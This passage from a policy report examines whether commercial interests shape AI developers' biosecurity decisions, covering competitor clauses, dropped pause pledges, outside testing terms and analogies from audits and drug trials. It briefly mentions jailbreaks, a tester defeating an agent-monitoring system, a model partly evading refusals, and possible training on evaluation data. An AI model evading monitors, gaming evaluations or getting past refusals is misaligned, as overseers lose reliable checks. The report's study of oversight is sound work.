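| Only B | 2.0% |
| Both | 2.1% |

If model B is already available, releasing model A raises the chance of an attack by only 0.1 percentage points, and the reverse is also true. Each company therefore finds a marginal risk of 0.1 points, although the two models together raise the chance by 1.1 points. The calculation is sound for a company that can't influence the other, but it is a poor rule for an industry because a law or an agreement that restrained both companies would remove the whole 1.1 points.

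The choice of baseline also matters. If each release may add up to 0.1 points to whatever is already available, ten releases can add a full point without breaking the rule. A fixed baseline prevents this, and OpenAI uses one to rate its models' abilities. It defines High by how much a model helps beyond the tools available in 2021, before the current generation of chatbots. A rival's release can therefore change the safeguards OpenAI requires for a High model, but not the model's rating.

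The comparison should also include only models that will stay available. Anthropic switched off its two best models in June 2026, but nobody can switch off a model that thousands of people have downloaded. In this respect, OpenAI was right to compare gpt-oss with other open models.

The day after OpenAI published the competitor clause, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it from people including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. The usual objection is that such clauses start a race to the bottom, which the framework's third condition is explicitly meant to prevent. That condition would keep OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer. But if every company promised only to be a little safer than the least careful one, that company would still roughly determine how safe the others were.

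The conditions are also hard to enforce. OpenAI promises to "rigorously confirm" that a rival lacks comparable safeguards, but companies publish so little about their safeguards that it would often have to guess. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether the overall risk had increased.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, advises on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. In every such judgment, the group may consider the baseline risk from competitors' models, and none of the three conditions applies. This part of the framework is less noticed but may matter more, because the company could give weight to a rival's weak safeguards without announcing it. It is not known whether OpenAI has done so. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a detailed critique, thezvi warned that OpenAI's own list of changes to the framework was incomplete, though he added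 that other developers did many of the things he criticised.

### Close calls in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that the model had not crossed the company's CB-2 threshold. *BioTIER* explains that this threshold concerns help for experts and the pursuit of novel biological weapons.

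The two statements can both be true, because a model might save a skilled team a lot of time on known agents without enabling the team to make anything new. But the verdict then depends on how Anthropic's staff interpret "novel" and "significantly", and someone with the same results could reasonably have decided the other way. Commercial interest would probably have the most influence in a case like this, because it could affect the verdict without anyone misreporting a score.

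Anthropic's later decisions are some evidence that the verdict didn't simply save it money. It launched Fable 5 with the biology filters that annoyed many customers, even though it had not found that the model crossed the higher threshold. When it narrowed the filters in August, it consulted experts inside and outside the company and kept blocking research that could be used for both good and harm. Customers' complaints evidently influenced the decision, but a disinterested assessor would also recommend loosening a filter that blocks questions about butterflies.

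Google sets an alert threshold below its Critical Capability Level, the level at which it considers a model dangerous without further measures. According to *BioTIER*, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but remained below the Critical Capability Level. It also placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below the Critical Capability Level, and applied precautionary safeguards to both models. An alert set well below the critical level gives the company time to prepare and leaves a margin in case testing doesn't bring out a model's full capabilities. Its value depends on the distance between the two levels, which Google chooses. The cost of these safeguards to Google isn't public, so the case is weak evidence for or against commercial influence.

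All three companies applied safeguards to their models (Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 3 Pro) without finding that the models had crossed the thresholds that would have required them. The obvious explanation is that the tests were inconclusive. A precaution is also easier to reverse than a formal finding, and less useful to someone who later sues the company. Developers do make formal findings, however. In November 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High, but it had already been applying the corresponding safeguards to its leading models for more than a year, so the finding probably added little to its obligations.

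### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0 removed that commitment. The company now publishes safety roadmaps with dated goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. It also separates what it thinks the whole industry should do from what it promises to do alone.

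Anthropic's main reason was competition. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Kaplan said it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". A board member, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

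This is the marginal risk argument applied to a whole company, and it has the same strengths and weaknesses. If customers would move to a less careful rival, a pause by Anthropic alone might make the world less safe. That conclusion would also suit Anthropic's investors, whether or not it is true. The pledge had become far more expensive to keep, because Anthropic's annualized revenue in the first half of 2026 was about sixteen times what it had been when Opus 4 launched.

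*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before breaking its pledge. But it argued that people had relied on the old promises, and that withdrawing them would make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another later. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, thought the specific commitments had been a mistake and that the company should have ambitious goals instead. By Anthropic's own account, the old policy had led to somewhat stronger safeguards and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies, but it had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology.

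Anthropic's earlier defence of the pledge is the best argument against dropping it. In 2025, according to Perrigo, the company argued that the policy gave it a financial reason to finish its safeguards early, because without them it could not release new models and would lose customers. The preparation for Opus 4 suggests that this incentive worked. Without the threat of a pause, an unfinished safeguard is less of a commercial problem, and the staff who build safeguards have a weaker case for money and attention from the company.

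The dated goals replace some of that pressure. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for such gaps. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal is more specific than a promise to pause if safety falls behind, and meeting it directly improves a biological safeguard. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and decided it had succeeded.

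### A pause without a pledge

Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November 2026 in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Dario Amodei announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he wrote that the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons depends on developers' safeguards and how they test them. The pause addresses risks in general, so it isn't evidence of a new biological finding.

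Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. At the offering price, even a 1% rise would have added about twenty times as much to the company's value as a month's delay cost it in revenue in the earlier example. Shareholders can't spend such gains unless they sell, and share prices move for many reasons. Still, the rise undermines the assumption that caution always costs a company money. Investors may think that a disaster would be worse for Anthropic than a late product, or that a pause makes favourable regulation more likely.

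Anthropic's pause is also hard to interpret. Nolan noted that the company faced mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies, so it had reputational reasons to do something visible. But it had also been considering the subject for some time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported in October that the company was preparing a policy on the speed of development. The pause does not cover models that Anthropic already sells, and without the old pledge the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to end the pause.

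### OpenAI rewrites its framework

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its Astra model approached the Critical threshold for hacking. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports the company's explanation that much of the document dated back to 2023 and that the rewrite was not only a response to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. The monitoring isn't specific to biology, but this is one of the few public figures for the resources a safeguard requires.

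The rewrite matters for biology because the same document covers both biology and cybersecurity. The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development of any model that reached Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity and set out the stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI had paused much of its work on Astra until it could meet a tougher security standard, so it seems to have followed at least the spirit of the rule. OpenAI seems not to have published a finished new version by the beginning of December 2026. When it does, that version may determine what the company has to do if a model reaches Critical in biology.

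Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team and divided its work, including biological risk, among other units. Outsiders can't yet tell whether this will give biosecurity more influence over ordinary product decisions or leave nobody senior responsible for it.

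The timing of such changes is weak evidence of commercial influence, because these companies release models so often that almost any revision will fall near a launch. Anthropic revised its policy eight days before it launched Opus 4, and OpenAI published its 2025 framework the day before it released o3. OpenAI also began the rewrite while Astra was close to a threshold. A better test is whether the old rule would have led to a different verdict on the model about to be released. This requires applying the old rule to the same evidence, which only the company can currently do.

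### What a case can't show

All these cases are public because a company announced them or a journalist found out. The most informative decisions may be missing, such as a model that a company quietly abandoned after a biological test, or one that it released after a brief, unreported internal argument. Companies also have more reason to publicise a costly precaution than a doubtful approval. The known cases therefore tend to make developers look more careful than they are.

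Outsiders see almost nothing of how companies deliberate over these decisions. In OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders can reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them. Employees may ask for a summary of the group's advice on a model, but OpenAI doesn't promise to tell the public when its leaders overrule the group. A record of how often that happened would be better evidence of commercial pressure than any of the published explanations. As Brundage and colleagues point out, outsiders usually can't tell whether a company softened or withheld an unfavourable finding.

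A precaution that costs a company little money is weak evidence of good motives. Suppose that an unbiased company would apply safeguards in nine out of ten cases like Opus 4, and that a company biased by revenue would do so in seven, because the safeguards are inexpensive and a scandal could lose it a lot of money. An observer who initially thought both kinds of company equally likely would, after seeing the safeguards, put the chance that this one was unbiased at only 56%. If the precaution were cancelling a product, and an unbiased company would do that in five cases out of ten and a biased one in only one, the chance would rise to 83%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why a decision by OpenAI not to release gpt-oss would have been so informative. Its decision to go ahead is much harder to interpret, because an unbiased company might well have done the same.

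Most importantly, nobody knows what a disinterested assessor would have decided. Epoch AI has no model to sell and largely agreed with Anthropic about Opus 4, but it saw only the published evidence. The reviewers of gpt-oss saw more, but OpenAI had asked them to improve a test, not to say whether the model was safe to release. A developer could find out by giving its complete results to a few outside experts and recording their verdict before telling them its own. No company seems to have done this.

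## Outside testers: access, time, contracts and pay

Outside testers can provide part of the second opinion that these release decisions lack. They have no model of their own to sell, and a few of them examine models before public release, sometimes with the safeguards removed. But the developer decides whether to give them access, which versions they see and how long they have.

### Twenty-two days with GPT-6.2 Astra

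SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a timeline for the testing of OpenAI's newest leading model. The testers received access on 26 October 2026 and delivered their first findings on 30 October. On 6 November, OpenAI sent them updated versions that were candidates for launch. The testers delivered their final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

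OpenAI supplied several versions of the same underlying model. Some had the full safeguards that customers would get. Another had its biological classifiers switched off but kept the refusals that OpenAI had trained into the model. A "railfree" version had neither safeguard. Comparing the versions lets a tester distinguish what the model can do, what its training makes it refuse, and what the finished product blocks.

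SecureBio concluded that there was no distinct step up in the model's biological ability. With classifiers off, it scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points above its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It did slightly better on one other knowledge test and worse on two. OpenAI's own results appear similar. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reads the system card as showing a slight decline on the tests for the High threshold and a small net gain on those for Critical. The two sets of tests differ, so the results agree only loosely. Still, comparisons like this are how outsiders would notice if a developer regularly scored its models low.

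The important finding was that the first version with classifiers off refused only 2.1% of requests on a benchmark built around one hazardous task. Earlier pre-release models in the same condition had refused all of them. In some cases the model replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one and kept helping. This was only partly reassuring, because someone could apply the same help to the dangerous input. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI provided an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused every request throughout.

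### How much the finding was worth

The testers had found a weakness in a second layer of protection. An ordinary customer who tried the task would still have faced the classifiers. The second layer matters because attackers can sometimes get past classifiers, and because a developer may switch them off for vetted users.

OpenAI might also have found the problem on its own. According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI adjusted both new models' refusals of high-risk requests after seeing them become less resistant to jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules). This may or may not be the same problem.

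The repair seems to have been a small burden for OpenAI, which made it between the first findings and the final report with no known delay to the launch. Its commercial interest and the public interest were therefore aligned, and the case shows that a developer will act on an outside finding when the burden is small. A finding that called for a three-month delay would be a much better test of an outsider's influence, but no such case in biology seems to be public.

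A perfect score after the repair shows only that the model now refuses the requests in that benchmark. A developer could in principle achieve this with a narrow fix that doesn't stop the model from helping with related tasks.

### What a short test can miss

Outside testers can find a glaring fault quickly. If a model refuses only 2.1% of dangerous requests, a single request has a 98% chance of exposing the problem. But if a safeguard fails once in every 1,000 attempts, testers would need about 3,000 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure. A patient attacker could use a script to make that many, while Brundage and colleagues report that outside testers often face "crushingly low" limits on how many requests they can send.

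They list other obstacles that use up testing time. Faults in the connection to the model may appear only after hours of testing. A developer may change the model partway through, which invalidates earlier results, or may serve a weaker version without telling the testers when its computers are busy. Outside teams also have far less computing power and fewer staff than the developer's own, so they can do less in the same number of days. Their tests often last only days and rarely more than a few weeks. SecureBio had one week with the pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April 2026. The 18 days between first access and final report on GPT-6.2 Astra were fairly long by that standard.

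Outside testers still had too little time before the launch to run an uplift trial, since the laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks. A developer could partly solve this by starting a trial on an earlier version, but the testers would then have to argue that the final model was similar enough for the results to apply.

Timing also affects what a finding can change. OpenAI had four days between SecureBio's final report and the launch. If the updated versions had contained a new and serious fault, the company would have had to fix and retest them over a weekend or announce a delay when its staff and customers were presumably ready for the release. The public had to rely on OpenAI's account until SecureBio published its summary on 2 December, fifteen days after the launch.

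### The AEF-1 standard

In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, RAND and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an independent test, which *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises. Testers need enough access to put any question to the model and, ideally, to see its internal workings. They need enough computing power to explore and revise their tests, and enough time to be thorough. They must also control the scope and methods of the test and how they present the results.

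Most of these conditions depend on the word "enough", and testers have to judge what counts as enough. That is probably unavoidable, because a week may be ample for a minor update but far too short for a new kind of model. The standard therefore works mainly through disclosure. Testers who had too little time should say so publicly, so that readers can discount the result.

SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has published its own rules for applying it. SecureBio asks developers for model versions without safety filters or safety training, and it says in its reports which versions it received. If it considers its access insufficient, it says that too.

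It asks the company to cover the cost of testing for some projects and takes no money for others. It discloses which arrangement applied in every public report, never accepts payment that depends on the result, and doesn't let any developer control its work. Covering costs is a weaker incentive than making a profit, but costs include salaries, so an organisation that relied on such payments would still need further projects to keep paying its staff.

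SecureBio shows developers a report before publication so that they can identify confidential business information for removal. They may not remove a result because it is unfavourable, and SecureBio states whether any deletions materially affect its conclusions. It decides separately what to withhold as an information hazard, either by checking the material against the questions that models should refuse under its BioTIER benchmark, or by consulting academics, civil society and governments. This is a practical response to unexplained omissions in system cards. Disputes are still possible, because a developer might call its elicitation methods a trade secret when readers need them to interpret the score.

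SecureBio also keeps some test questions to itself. If a developer had trained its model on the known questions, SecureBio could tell because the model would do much worse on the hidden ones. Suppose a model scored 61% on 100 known questions and 45% on 100 hidden ones of equal difficulty. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 40. SecureBio withholds the answers to its private tests and reports only overall scores, so that a developer can't pick out the failed questions and train on them. It also plants distinctive strings of text in the tests to help it notice leaks. SecureBio forbids developers from training on its evaluation data, but these precautions matter because companies often decline to guarantee that they won't train on such data, according to Brundage and colleagues.

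SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that nobody can quote its findings out of context. It does so only "where public disclosure is appropriate", and it decides when that is. It also reviews its own work against a standard it helped to write, so the doubts about developers' self-assessment apply here too, even if less money is at stake. Another member of the forum could provide a check by reviewing the test, including the parts that can't be published.

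### What the testers control and what they don't

The table divides the main decisions in a pre-release test of this kind, conducted under SecureBio's rules and without a law that compels access.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether outsiders test the model at all | Developer |
| Which versions they receive, and for how long | Developer, after requests from the testers |
| Questions, methods and interpretation | Testers |
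| What to remove from the public report | Testers, after the developer identifies business secrets |
| Whether a finding delays the launch | Developer |

Adan and colleagues similarly distinguish between authority over an evaluation's design and authority over the resources it needs, such as computing power, funding and access to the model. Among the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, those that controlled the design but not the resources were never more than partly independent. The sample is small, and most of the projects had different aims from a biosecurity test. But the distinction fits SecureBio's position well, since it can write any question it likes but cannot test the next model unless OpenAI provides it.

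Their distinction also helps in reading system cards, because outsiders can contribute to a test without having any say over it. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test called Bio-Probe, in which the model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. Seven academics supplied 21 unpublished results for it, but the test is OpenAI's own. The same card includes an exploratory test in which an outside company, Sequitur Research, examined how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out by itself. Counting the outsiders in a card tells a reader very little about independence. It is more useful to know who could have published a bad result against the developer's wishes.

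### Private contracts and the next invitation

SecureBio's rules are stricter than the usual practice that Brundage and colleagues described in a January 2026 survey. Developers and testers negotiated the terms of each test privately, and even regulators could rarely see them. Most testers could only send questions to a model and read its answers. System cards sometimes did not name the testers, and Google DeepMind typically named none, so outsiders couldn't ask the testers what they had found or whether they were free to discuss it. Where published sources were lacking, the survey relied on its authors' own experience. The authors who work for testing organisations know the contracts better than almost anyone else, but their account is hard to check because of the secrecy they criticise.

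Developers have promised little outside testing in their own policies. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide for outside assessment "as appropriate", and OpenAI says it will work with third parties "when available and feasible". A company could skip outside testing for a model without breaking any of these promises.

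A tester who wants access to a developer's next model has a reason not to annoy that developer. Brundage and colleagues write that testers may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could jeopardise their access. This applies even to a tester who takes no money, because an organisation that exists to test advanced models has little to do without access to them.

The developer's choice of testers could distort results even if every tester ignored the pressure. Two honest teams may read ambiguous results differently, one usually seeing danger where the other sees noise. If the developer invites back only the second team, the public will see a run of reassuring reports, all written in good faith. Rules about honesty or payment don't prevent this. Preventing it would require someone other than the developer to assign the testers, or a commitment to keep the same testers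 for several models.

There is some evidence that developers keep working with testers who criticize their models. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's model refused only 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused more than 90%. In the same report, the testers thanked OpenAI's staff and said they looked forward to working with developers again. They later tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, so OpenAI evidently hadn't ended their access. This example covers only one developer and one tester, though, and a tester who lost access over a critical report might be barred by contract from saying so.

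### What the industry wants from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade body, takes a narrower view of outside testing. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) holds that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but don't replace it. It divides them into checks of the developer's own tests, independent tests with different methods, and help from specialists the developer lacks. These specialists add to the developer's capacity but don't examine its claims, so a developer can work with excellent outside biologists for years without any independent check of its conclusions.

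The forum has sensible reasons for limiting outside testing. Qualified testers are scarce. A model without safeguards is dangerous, and a careless tester could leak it, so the forum wants testers to prove that they can protect sensitive material before they receive it. When a developer reports that a model falls just below a threshold, a small error can change the verdict, so the forum is right to suggest that outsiders focus their limited effort on repeating those tests.

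The main disagreement is over how much information outside testers should get. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving them "only the minimum information necessary", while Charnock and colleagues want them to have the same access as employees doing similar work, and want the company to explain any refusal. The minimum is enough for testers who already know what to ask for, but those looking for a problem that the developer has overlooked, or prefers not to mention, don't know in advance which document will reveal it. Security is a good reason to control how testers handle the information, perhaps by having them work in the developer's building, but a weaker reason to let the developer decide what is relevant.

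The forum also wants developers to bring in outsiders at the times and in the depth most likely to give useful results. That leaves the timing and depth up to the companies, which also fund the forum. To its credit, the forum called the field immature and acknowledged that there were still no sustainable ways to pay for assessments.

### Testers inside the company

Some testers have recently worked inside the companies. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't question the model involved, and had so much material that they had to hand much of the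 analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host such embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive promised a continuing arrangement.

None of this work concerned biology, and Charnock and colleagues don't include biology among the three areas they would start with. They chose risks from a company's internal use of AI, which outsiders can hardly study any other way. But embedded evaluators would also be valuable for biosecurity. In the earlier worked example, the faults that readers couldn't detect were extra test runs, half-hearted elicitation and a threshold chosen after the score was known. A tester who receives a finished model learns nothing about these. Someone with access to the company's records could count the runs, see how much computing each used and check when the staff wrote down the threshold.

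Besides wanting to keep their technology secret, developers are likely to worry that embedded evaluators will uncover improprieties that harm the company's reputation or expose it to lawsuits, according to the same paper. The paper proposes detailed public reports at least every three months, with a narrow right for the developer to remove sensitive material, and a route for taking unresolved concerns to the company's board. The usefulness of the September promises will depend on terms like these, because a company could keep its promise to the letter by admitting two visitors and barring them from publishing anything.

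### Who pays the testers

Testers depend on developers for access, but their money can come from elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues report that assessment organisations are generally funded by a mixture of charity and payments from AI companies. Charities have no model to sell, though some have their own interest in finding biological risk. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls charitable funding unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund. This is one of several alternatives that other industries have already tried.

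Governments can pay testers more steadily. Britain's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. It is much larger than METR, which has 21 to 50 employees, but its annual budget is still less than Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has considerably less money. Both have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, with deeper access than most outsiders receive.

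Biology has been a priority for Britain's AISI from early on. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the misuse of chemical and biological abilities first among the subjects it tests. A government body can in principle also consult classified information about real attackers, which no private tester has. But the public may learn less from government testing. Brundage and colleagues found that governments rarely publish their assessments, although Britain publishes more than most.

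Government testers are paid from public funds, so they do not need to please a client, but they can still have conflicts of interest. A government that hopes to attract AI companies, or wants its own industry to stay ahead of a rival country's, has a reason to avoid offending developers. Where testing is voluntary, a government institute also needs developers' goodwill, as a charity does.

The European Commission pays outside specialists under contract, so they aren't paid by the developer and the Commission doesn't have to employ all the experts itself. It still has to know enough to judge their work. In one joint exercise by the international network of government institutes, the Commission's AI Office ran tests that others had designed. Adan and colleagues treat this as a form of dependence too, because a body that can run a test but not design one has to accept someone else's view of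 what counts as dangerous.

### When a developer invests in its tester

In November 2025 OpenAI led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, a young company that develops defences against biological threats and also tests models for AI companies. An investment creates a more lasting tie than a fee, because a tester can finish a paid job and turn down the next one but can't easily remove a shareholder.

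The stake could push a judgment either way. OpenAI makes far more from selling models than it could from a small biosecurity company, so it benefits from mild findings, and the founders have reason not to displease it because they may need its money again. But a company that sells defences does better when customers believe the danger is growing, and so do its investors. These interests might partly cancel out, but that isn't assured, because they could be of very different sizes.

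OpenAI can reasonably reply that somebody has to pay for defences against biological attack, and that companies whose products may increase the risk should contribute. This is a good argument for the investment, but not for treating Red Queen Bio's tests of OpenAI's models as independent. In this report's terms, they are second-party assessments, and a system card that mentions them should also mention OpenAI's stake. It would also be a problem if Red Queen Bio tested a rival's model, because OpenAI would then own part of a company that held its competitor's confidential information.

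SecureBio's rules don't clearly settle a case like this. They bar developers from exercising organisational or financial control over its work, but a minority shareholder may have neither kind of control. Its stake could influence an assessor solely because the founders hope for more money in the next investment round. A rule that assessors may not accept investment from companies whose models they test would be easier to enforce than a rule about control. It would also cost the field money when few others are offering any.

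### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

The UK AI Biosecurity Lab combines £100 million of public money with up to £200 million in credits and support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its stated task is to develop defences against biological threats, not to grade the companies' models. On that description there is little conflict of interest, because the companies would be helping to pay for protection that benefits everyone.

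The lab would have a conflict of interest if ministers began asking it whether new models were safe. It would be an obvious place to ask, because few people understand both AI and dangerous pathogens, and its staff would understand both. Up to two-thirds of its resources would then come from two of the companies it was judging, and none from their competitors.

The form of the support matters as much as the amount. Credits let the lab use the companies' models without paying, and they probably cost the companies much less than their face value. They also tie the lab's work to those models. Adan and colleagues count a charitable grant as a resource that the evaluator controls, but credits as only partly under its control, because the provider may be able to withdraw them. A commitment for a fixed number of years that the companies couldn't cancel would remove much of that problem.

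Even at a lab that works only on defence, scientists may be among the first to notice that a model has become much more useful for dangerous work, because they will presumably use the models every day on real biological problems. The lab's founders could settle in advance whom the scientists should tell, and whether they may do so without asking the company first. The government already has a separate institute for testing models, so the simplest arrangement would be for the scientists to report to that institute and leave the grading to it.

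## Paid assessors in other industries

Nobody seems to have tested whether people who assess AI models report different findings when the developer pays them, but researchers have measured how payment affects assessors in other industries. The best causal evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists randomly assigned factories to one of two ways of choosing and paying their pollution auditors.

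### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify those who filed false reports. But a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, and plants reported paying about 24,000 (then around $480), so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

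*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers and the regulator changed this system for two years. Of 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, 233 followed new rules and 240 kept the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually about ten days later. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

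Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants under the old rules, where auditors weren't expecting it. The auditors had reported that 7% of those plants exceeded the legal limit for fine particles in smoke, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat measurements. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the repeat readings.

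Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors hid roughly two-thirds of the violations under the old rules and about one in seven under the new rules.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms reported readings within the limit 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules than at their other clients, so the improvement can't be explained by honest firms joining the scheme while dishonest ones stayed out.

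Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the economists' research network J-PAL, puts the cut at 28%. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reduction. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit. Accurate reports changed behaviour mainly at plants that could expect a severe penalty.

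### How much the experiment proves

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They think the parts depended on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still make up the readings, and auditors could still win new clients through a reputation for leniency if they weren't assigned at random. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

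The development blogger gulzar05 (2015) called the old system a "very bad, even disingenuous, baseline", because some Indian states already assigned independent auditors at random for small building works. This is a fair objection to generalising from the size of the effect, since regulators, auditors and plants had all told the researchers beforehand that the audits were unreliable. A specialist evaluator with published rules and a scientific reputation starts from a much better baseline, so changing who pays it would probably alter its findings less. But the objection doesn't weaken the evidence that the terms of an audit can change what an auditor reports.

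In 2015 Gujarat extended the reform to the whole state. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. The plants are therefore paying again, but they can't use the money to reward a lenient auditor. This suggests that who chooses the auditor and sets the fee matters more than who pays. India's national Environment Audit Rules, in force since August 2025, also provide for random assignment, as Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear lines of authority and poor transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility. Duflo and colleagues also worried that, over a longer period, the people who repeat the measurements might start colluding with the auditors.

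### Sponsored drug trials

In drug trials, as in AI assessments but not pollution audits, the company that sells the product often designs the test as well as paying for it. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a Cochrane review of medical research, covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

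Lundh and his colleagues looked for an explanation in the quality of the studies and mostly didn't find one. Sponsored studies were no worse at randomising patients or following them up, and they were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). But their conclusions matched their own results less often. The reviewers concluded that there was an industry bias beyond what standard checklists for study quality could explain.

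A well-run trial can still favour its sponsor because of decisions made before and after it. *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality*, a 2003 review, suggested that companies tested their drugs against unsuitable alternatives and that unfavourable results went unpublished. Similar problems can arise in AI uplift trials if the comparison group is allowed unsuitable tools or a developer leaves unfavourable trials unpublished.

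Company-funded trials could also produce better results without any bias, because companies may mostly pay for trials of drugs that they have good reason to expect will work. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. A drug appeared substantially more effective when its own manufacturer had paid for the trial. For example, ScienceBlog reports that the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding. With so few trials, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in eight, so the wider pattern in Oostrom's data is stronger evidence than this example.

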